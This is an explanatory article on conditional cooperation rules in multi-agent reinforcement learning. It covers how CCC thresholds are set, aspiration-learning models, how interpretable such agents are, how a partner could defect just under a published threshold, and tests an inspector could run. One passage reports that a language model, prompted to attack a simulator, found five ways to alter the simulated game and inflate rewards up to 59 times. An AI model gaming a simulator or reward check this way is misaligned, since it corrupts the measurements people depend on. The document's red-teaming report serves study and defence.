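Many differences between cooperative partners' actions are harmless, and an agent that treats them as defections can't sustain cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a strategy called Grim, which defects forever once its partner takes any action that its own cooperative policy wouldn't have chosen. In Coins, two Grim agents earned 2 points each, the same as two defectors, while two cooperators earned 68 each. Against a pure cooperator, Grim scored the same as a pure defector, so it must have started defecting almost immediately. Two amTFT agents, which judged actions by their effect on payoffs, earned 63 points each.

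CCC also overlooks differences that don't affect its reward, but it can misjudge a willing partner whose cooperation pays a different amount.

Suppose a CCC agent trained with partners who never caught a young fish, so it expects 3 points for each fish its partner should let through. It then meets a clumsy partner that catches a fifth of the young fish by accident. The agent receives an average of 2.4 points per fish, below its threshold of 2.85, and punishes the partner. The agent can't tell from its own catch whether the partner was clumsy or greedy, because a partner that took a fifth of the young fish on purpose would leave it the same number.

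The opposite mismatch makes the agent too lenient. If it trained with clumsy partners, its benchmark is 2.4 and its threshold is 2.28. A more skillful partner could then eat 24% of the young fish on purpose, and the agent would accept this as normal cooperation. A deployed agent could become easier to exploit in this way as other designers improve their agents, even though the game and its own policies haven't changed.

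### When the benchmark follows experience

An agent could try to track both kinds of change by updating its benchmark from the rewards it receives. Players in *aspiration models* adjust their target payoffs in a similar way. A player who does at least as well as the target is satisfied and repeats its last action, while a dissatisfied player may try something else.

In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998), two such players repeatedly play a game with two actions each. The further a player's payoff falls short of its aspiration, the more likely it is to switch actions. Aspirations follow past payoffs, apart from occasional random shifts. Karandikar and colleagues proved that if aspirations move slowly enough and the random shifts are rare enough, both players end up cooperating most of the time, including in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

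The standard payoffs help to explain why. Suppose both players aspire to 2 points a round.

- If both defect, each gets 1 point, so both are dissatisfied and may switch.
- If only one defects, the victim gets nothing and may switch.
- If both cooperate, each gets 3 points and neither has a reason to switch.

Mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players, so they tend to settle there if their aspirations stay near 2 for long enough. If aspirations adjust too quickly, a few bad rounds could make mutual defection satisfactory. For example, if a player's aspiration moves 90% of the way toward each new payoff, being exploited once for a payoff of 0 lowers it from 2 to 0.2, and the 1 point from mutual defection then satisfies that player. If it moves only 1% of the way, the same round lowers it to 1.98.

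Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, extended this approach to more players and actions. Each player divides *M* units between itself and a group fund. Keeping a unit always pays the player more than contributing it, but everyone does best if all players contribute everything. A satisfied player repeats its last contribution, and a dissatisfied one picks a contribution at random. The aspiration $A_t$ then moves toward the latest reward $r_t$:

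$$A_{t+1}=\lambda A_t+(1-\lambda)r_t .$$

The closer λ is to 1, the more slowly the aspiration moves. Stimpson and Goodrich started aspirations above the payoff from full cooperation. When aspirations fall slowly from there, full cooperation is usually the first outcome to satisfy everyone, and the players then stay there. In 500 simulated games for each setting, pairs of players usually reached full cooperation or came close. Larger groups did worse, and with ten players and a moderate number of actions, the average reward approached half the reward from full cooperation. Players using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, mostly ended up contributing nothing.

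The same falling aspirations can lead a player to accept exploitation. The best response to defectors who contribute nothing is to contribute nothing too. But if the player's aspiration falls too far before the player happens to try that, the player can be satisfied with the slightly lower payoff from contributing one unit. It will then keep contributing and be "indefinitely exploited", in Stimpson and Goodrich's words.

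They proved that slow enough adjustment makes this as unlikely as the designer wants, provided that the aspiration doesn't start below the payoff from mutual defection. For *M* = 10, their formulas give these minimum chances of learning to contribute nothing:

| λ | Minimum chance | Approximate scale of time needed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 20 rounds |
| 0.99 | 60% | 100 rounds |
| 0.999 | Over 99.9% | 1,000 rounds |

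The actual chances are higher than these minimums, but the safety comes with a slow response. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose aspiration has settled at 3 might suddenly face a constant defector. While dissatisfied, the player chooses at random and averages 0.5 points a round. With λ at 0.99, its aspiration takes about 160 rounds to fall below 1, the payoff from mutual defection. In about half of those rounds, it cooperates and the partner exploits it.

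Initial aspirations can also matter. In *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994) required aspirations to match the players' long-run average payoffs, and more than one outcome can meet this condition. In the standard game, two players meet it if both aspire to 3 and get 3, or if both aspire to 1 and get 1.

The benchmark also depends on whose payoffs it is learned from. In *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma* (Vega-Redondo and Palomino, 1999), members of a large population meet new partners every round and share one aspiration, which follows a measure such as the population's average payoff. Fewer than half of them cooperate in the long run. An agent that based its benchmark on the average payoff of everyone around it might therefore learn to expect much less than it would get under full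 cooperation.

These results don't apply directly to CCC, because a CCC agent always defects when its payoffs fall below its benchmark. In an aspiration model, a player whose payoffs fall short tries a different action, which is how two players can escape mutual defection.

Adding a moving benchmark to CCC would also let a partner gradually defect more often without a response. Suppose the agent judges each block of 1,000 rounds separately, then uses its average payoff from that block as the benchmark for the next. The threshold stays 5% below the benchmark. A partner who defects in just under 5% of rounds lowers the benchmark from 3 to about 2.85, so it can defect in almost 10% of rounds in the next block. By the fourteenth block, it can defect in about half of all rounds. It then earns about 4 points a round, and the agent earns less than 1.5. With a fixed benchmark, the partner could not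 defect in more than 5% of rounds for long without a response.

Crandall and Goodrich (2008) later addressed the conflict between adapting and resisting exploitation in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*. Their agent knows its own actions and payoffs but not those of the other agents. They required it to avoid exploitation by hostile partners and to find nearly efficient outcomes with partners inclined to cooperate. A CCC agent has to meet similar requirements with equally little information during play, but its benchmark comes from simulated games and so doesn't depend on its current partner.

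A designer could combine the two approaches by letting the benchmark move but not below a fixed floor. With a floor of 2.7 and an alpha of 0.05, the threshold never falls below 2.57, so a partner can't defect in more than 14.5% of rounds for long without a response. But the agent also can't adjust to a fall in payoffs of more than 14.5%. Lowering the floor would let it adjust to larger falls but would permit equally more defection, because defection and a fall in payoffs have the same effect on its total reward.

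## How simple the rule is once its learned parts are counted

A minimum value for the benchmark would add one more setting to a rule that Peysakhovich and Lerer call "simple to understand". They say this directly after their theorem, where the agent compares its average reward with a single fixed number. An agent that can play Fishery or Pong has many more parts. Lerer and Peysakhovich use the same phrase for amTFT, which also has to estimate what its partner's moves are worth. In both papers, the phrase describes the idea behind the rule better than the finished program.

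### An inventory of the parts

| Part | Source |
|---|---|
| Comparison of the agent's total with the threshold | Designer |
| Slack (alpha), percentile (*q*) and number of simulated games (*k*) | Designer |
| Definition of cooperation as the largest summed reward | Designer |
| Choice of selfish play as the punishment | Designer |
| A cooperative policy for each player | Training |
| A selfish policy for each player | Training |
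| Simulator | Designer, or an existing game |
| The agent's range of totals with a cooperator, and with a defector | Simulated games |

The comparison takes a few lines of pseudocode, but the policies are far larger. The Fishery networks follow the design that Lerer and Peysakhovich used for Coins, which has about 65,000 learned numbers on a 5-by-5 board. Four such policies have about 260,000 in total. The agent acts with its own two policies and uses the partner's two in the simulated games. If the designer computes the thresholds in advance, the agent needs only its own two networks and a list with one threshold for each step.

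During play, the agent monitors only its own reward, but its cooperative policy was trained on both players' rewards. The designer has therefore given it information about the partner's interests before play begins. Eccles and colleagues describe rules of this type as "hand-coded meta-policies" that choose between pretrained policies.

Stastny and colleagues define a norm as consisting of policies that comply with it, policies for punishing violations, and a rule for judging whether a violation has happened. CCC has all three, but only the rule for judging is short enough to read, and even that depends on a threshold from simulated games.

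Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three things that people may mean when they call a model transparent. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the same three:

- **A person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time.** Anyone can check whether 56 points is more than 50.9, so CCC's decision to punish passes this test. The agent's next move doesn't, because it comes from a network.
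- **Each part has an intuitive explanation.** CCC does fairly well here, since alpha, *q* and the two policies all have a clear purpose. But Lipton excludes models with highly engineered inputs, and the threshold comes close to being one. A figure of 50.9 points means little to someone who doesn't know which policies produced it.
- **People understand the training method well enough to know that it will work on a new problem.** CCC fails this test, as deep learning generally does. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that training on summed rewards is like training one agent that controls both players, so the usual convergence results apply. They add that selfish self-play may not converge. Even the usual results are for simpler learners than deep networks.

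Lipton also warns that a long enough list of rules can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. CCC has the opposite problem, because its rule is very short but relies on large networks.

### What a partner can work out

Clarity in Axelrod's sense depends on what the partner can work out. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner can work out the agent's total payoff from the moves both have made. If it also knows the threshold, it can calculate exactly when punishment will start. In Fishery, the partner can't do this even if the designer publishes the threshold, because it knows how many young fish it let go but not how many of them the agent caught.

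Experimenting with the agent can also mislead the partner. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example, a partner who had cooperated for 1,000 rounds could defect 53 times before the agent responded. Long before then, the partner might reasonably conclude that defection had no consequences.

The delay probably also makes CCC harder to learn from. Like amTFT, CCC switches between two distinct policies, but a partner has to connect the punishment with defections that may have started long before.

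An agent could help by announcing how far its total is above the threshold. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest adding explicit signals to rules like amTFT, though they don't test any. In Fishery, the players would need a way to send messages, and the partner would have to believe them. A dishonest agent could exaggerate its shortfall to get extra fish as an apology.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies games in which players exchange code before they play, so that each program can take the other's code into account. In such a game, a CCC agent would have to share its networks and thresholds too, because its code alone doesn't determine whom it punishes.

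A partner that has the full program may still be unable to use it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that programs in a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament could read each other's code, but analyzing it proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. A later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead. Simulation would suit CCC better, since a partner could test different strategies against a copy of the agent. The partner could confirm that constant defection would leave it worse off than cooperating, but it could also learn how much defection the agent tolerates.

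### What an inspector can learn from the code

An inspector with access to the program can confirm that it makes the right comparison, but can't tell from the code alone how the agent will treat a particular partner. In the earlier Fishery example, an agent trained with skillful partners had a threshold of 2.85 points per fish, and one trained with clumsy partners had a threshold of 2.28. If a partner leaves the agent 2.5 points per fish, the first agent will punish and the second will cooperate, although both run the same code.

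Training can even change the standard of cooperation that an agent follows. Stastny and colleagues trained agents on the game described earlier, in which one option gives 4 to the first player and 1 to the second, and the other gives 2 to each. Some agents had the goal of maximizing the total, which should have led them to the first option. In some runs they learned the equal split instead, and Stastny and colleagues discarded those policies. Someone who knew only the agents' goal would have expected the first player to get 4 a round, but these agents had learned to aim for 2.

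Programs that share a rule's name can also work differently. Stastny and colleagues describe their agents as a version of amTFT, but they changed how the agents judge and punish. Long simulated games had made the estimates of a partner's gain so noisy that the agents detected defections that hadn't happened. The new version therefore compares only the immediate rewards of the partner's actual move and the cooperative one. It also punishes by trying to minimize the partner's reward, whereas the original switches to selfish play. Someone inspecting a CCC agent would likewise need to know how the designer trained the punishment policy, because the theorem requires selfish policies that form an equilibrium.

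Inspectors can still test a learned part by observing its behavior. Eccles and colleagues tested their niceness network in Coins by running 100 games and averaging the network's scores for each kind of move. Taking the other player's coin scored −0.35, while taking one's own coin and taking no coin both scored within 0.01 of zero. The network had learned to identify the harmful move, at least in situations like those in the 100 games. An inspector could test CCC's cooperative policy in a similar way by counting how many young fish it eats.

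### What the designer has to decide

Maximizing the sum of rewards assumes that one player's points are worth the same as the other's, so it is not a neutral definition of cooperation. In the game with payoffs of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, the first option has the larger total, 5 against 4. If the designer measures the second player's rewards in units a third as large, the payoffs become 4 and 3 or 2 and 6. The second option now has the larger total, 8 against 7, though the players' situation has not changed.

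The Nash standard, one of several that Stastny and colleagues list, avoids this problem by multiplying the two players' payoffs, each measured from what the player gets if cooperation fails (zero here). The product is 4 for both options in the original units and 12 for both in the new ones, so changing the units doesn't affect how the options compare. Another standard maximizes the payoff of whoever is worse off. Like the sum, it depends on the units, favoring the second option in the original units and the first in the new ones. All of these standards treat the players impartially, but they can recommend different outcomes.

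Peysakhovich and Lerer defend the sum of the players' payoffs as a natural choice in symmetric games like theirs, and acknowledge that people also care about inequality and social norms. In the amTFT paper, they explain that a designer can train the cooperative policy for a different goal without changing the rest of the method. The same is true of CCC, except that the new policy would also change the simulated games and therefore the threshold.

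Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when two designers choose different standards. In their variant of Coins, two coins appear at once. Both players must step on the "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and only the player of the matching color can collect the "disagreement coin". Always taking the cooperation coin produces the largest total payoff but benefits one player more. A standard that also values equality lets the disadvantaged player take some disagreement coins.

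The table gives results for pairs of amTFT agents. A score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two standards, and 0 means cooperation failed.

| Goal of the player in one role | Goal of the player in the other role | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Largest total | 0.82 |
| Total and equality | Total and equality | 0.95 |
| Largest total | Total and equality | 0.12 |
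| Total and equality | Largest total | 0.92 |

Disagreement about goals ruined cooperation only when the disadvantaged player valued equality and its partner wanted the largest total. This is probably because only the disadvantaged player has a use for the extra coins. When it values equality, it takes some of them, and its partner treats this as defection. When the goals are reversed, the disadvantaged player doesn't take the extra coins, though its partner would have allowed it, so the partner has nothing to punish.

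In the simpler game with two options, the amTFT agents earned nothing whenever they chose different options. They didn't treat this disagreement as defection, so they had no response to it. A CCC agent would detect the missing payoffs, but it could only switch to its selfish policy. That policy might choose the same option as before, since the first player also prefers the first option for selfish reasons.

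Stastny and colleagues propose agents that accept more than one standard. Such an agent punishes its partner only if the partner's behavior fits none of the standards the agent accepts. The arrangement that scored 0.12 rose to 0.91 when the player aiming for the largest total also accepted the other standard. But a flexible agent gives way to a stubborn one. In the game with two options, a flexible first player ends up with 2 points a round if its partner accepts only the equal split. That is better than nothing, but because flexible agents give way, designers have a reason to make their own agents stubborn.

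A flexible CCC agent could have one threshold for each standard and cooperate while its total reward is above the lowest. But because the agent sees only its own reward, it couldn't tell a partner with a different standard from a selfish partner who left it with the same reward. Accepting more standards would therefore have the same effect as adding slack.

### The case for separate parts

CCC attaches a short rule to several black boxes, but it still has some advantages. One is that each punishment has an exact explanation. If the agent records its total, its threshold and its current policy, the record might show that it began to defect at step 412 because it had 180 points and needed 183. Lipton distinguishes this kind of transparency from explanations that people construct afterward, which may not describe how a model works. The record narrows the search for what caused the shortfall,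 but it doesn't show whether the cause was the partner, bad luck or a faulty threshold.

The designer can also test or replace one part without rebuilding the others. For a game of 1,000 steps, the thresholds form a single curve of 1,000 numbers. The designer could publish this curve, and others could test it for false alarms against their own cooperative partners.

Publishing the curve would make it easier to exploit. Lipton gives the example of credit scores. A company that computes them cited interpretability as a reason for its choice of model, but borrowers can raise their scores without becoming better at repaying debts, for instance by asking for higher credit limits. A partner who knows a CCC agent's threshold could similarly defect just little enough to keep the agent's payoff above it, though a small alpha would limit the harm.

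The best argument for CCC's simplicity is that its threshold doesn't have to come from trained policies. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that the rule needs "only information about payoff rates". A designer could measure those rates in real games between partners known to cooperate. Given records of 200 such games, the designer could use the tenth percentile at each step as the threshold, without a simulator or a model of the partner.

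The payoff from being exploited would be harder to measure, but a rough figure is enough when alpha is small. In Fishery, that payoff can't be below zero. Using zero in the earlier worked example would lower the threshold from 50.9 to 49.4, making the agent slightly more lenient.

In Fishery, a programmer could also write both policies by hand. A cooperator walks to the nearest mature fish and leaves young ones alone, while a selfish player walks to the nearest fish of any age. With measured payoff rates, the agent would have no trained parts, and its owner could describe it in a paragraph. Someone would still have to confirm that the players in the recorded games had cooperated. If they had all eaten a tenth of the young fish, they would have averaged 2.8 points per fish instead of 3, making the benchmark about 7% too low.

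Harder games need more complicated policies, but language models can now write some of these as readable programs. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write Python programs for ten-player versions of Gathering and Cleanup. Each model revised its program three times after seeing the results. The table gives the whole group's reward per step.

| | Gathering | Cleanup |
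|---|---|---|
| Best programs by a language model | 4.59 | 2.75 |
| Hand-written program that walks to the nearest apple | 1.29 | 0.10 |
| Q-learning | 0.77 | −0.16 |

Gallego could also read the programs to find out why some did better. The best programs for Cleanup sent more players to clean the river when it was more polluted, while weaker ones gave players fixed roles.

These programs had access to the full state of the game, unlike agents in Fishery. All ten players also ran the same program. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) points out that cooperation in this kind of setup comes from joint optimization, so it isn't an equilibrium between self-interested players. This matters less for CCC. Its cooperative policy also comes from joint optimization, but its threshold and punishment policy give a selfish partner a reason to cooperate.

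Generated programs bring a different risk because they can alter the simulated game. When Gallego prompted another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to attack the system, it found five ways to do this. They raised the reward by up to 59 times and also improved the fairness measures. If a CCC agent took its benchmark from such a simulator, the benchmark would be far higher than the payoff any partner could provide.

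### Compared with tit-for-tat and fully learned policies

Tit-for-tat is simple in every sense discussed here. At the other extreme, a designer can train a single policy *end to end*, so that it learns when to retaliate along with everything else.

| | Tit-for-tat | CCC | Policy trained end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned parts | None | Policies and, through them, the threshold | The whole policy |
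| Memory of the partner's conduct | Last move | Agent's total reward | Whatever the policy learns to store |
| How to predict punishment | Look at the last move | Compare the total with the threshold | Test the policy |
| How to change its leniency | Rewrite the rule | Change alpha or *q* | Retrain |

A policy trained end to end can be easy to interpret. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained players for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player remembered only the last round. Such a policy is four numbers, the probabilities of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of that round. Tit-for-tat and some other rules that can sustain cooperation take this form.

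The players didn't find them. Each game had a 5% chance of ending after every round, and play began as if both had just cooperated, which should have helped. Cooperation emerged reliably only when the payoff for defecting was so low that the game was no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. The resulting policies were easier to read than CCC but weren't useful.

Self-play can find cooperative and selfish policies when the designer changes the rewards, but it often fails to find a reciprocal rule for switching between them. This is a good reason to write the comparison by hand. Other training methods can find such a rule, including the one that did about as well as CCC in Coins, but they don't produce a separate threshold to inspect.

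### Checks an inspector could run

An inspector with a copy of the agent, the simulator and some other cooperative policies could test most of what the code leaves open:

1. **Recompute the threshold.** The inspector runs new simulated games in a clean copy of the simulator and compares the curves. In the earlier noisy game, a difference of 5 or 10 points after 1,000 steps could be chance with batches of 32 games. A difference of 50 points would indicate an error.
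2. **Compare training runs.** The inspector trains several agents with the same code and applies their thresholds to the same records of rewards. This requires no new games with partners, because the comparison uses only the agent's total. If one agent would punish where another would cooperate, the code doesn't determine the verdict.
3. **Count false alarms over whole games.** The partners should be cooperators from other training runs and, if possible, from other designers. If the agent gets through 300 independent games without punishing anyone, the inspector can be 95% confident that it punishes such partners in fewer than 1% of games.
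4. **Defect late.** A partner cooperates for 100, 500 or 900 steps and then defects. The inspector records how much the agent loses before it responds, which constant defectors can't reveal.
5. **Simulate mutual defection.** The inspector confirms that the threshold is higher than what the agent earns when both players defect.
6. **Train a learner against the fixed agent.** Lerer and Peysakhovich recommend this as a test of whether a partner can find any way to cheat. In Coins, their learners exploited an agent that always cooperated but learned to cooperate with amTFT. Against a CCC agent in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, with alpha at 0.05, a learner shouldn't average more than 3.10 points a round in the long run. A higher average would point to a fault beyond the intended slack.
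7. **Vary the standard of cooperation.** The inspector pairs the agent with partners trained to maximize the total, to equalize payoffs or to follow another impartial standard, and records which of them it punishes. Other designers could then find out before play whether the agent would treat their own as a defector.
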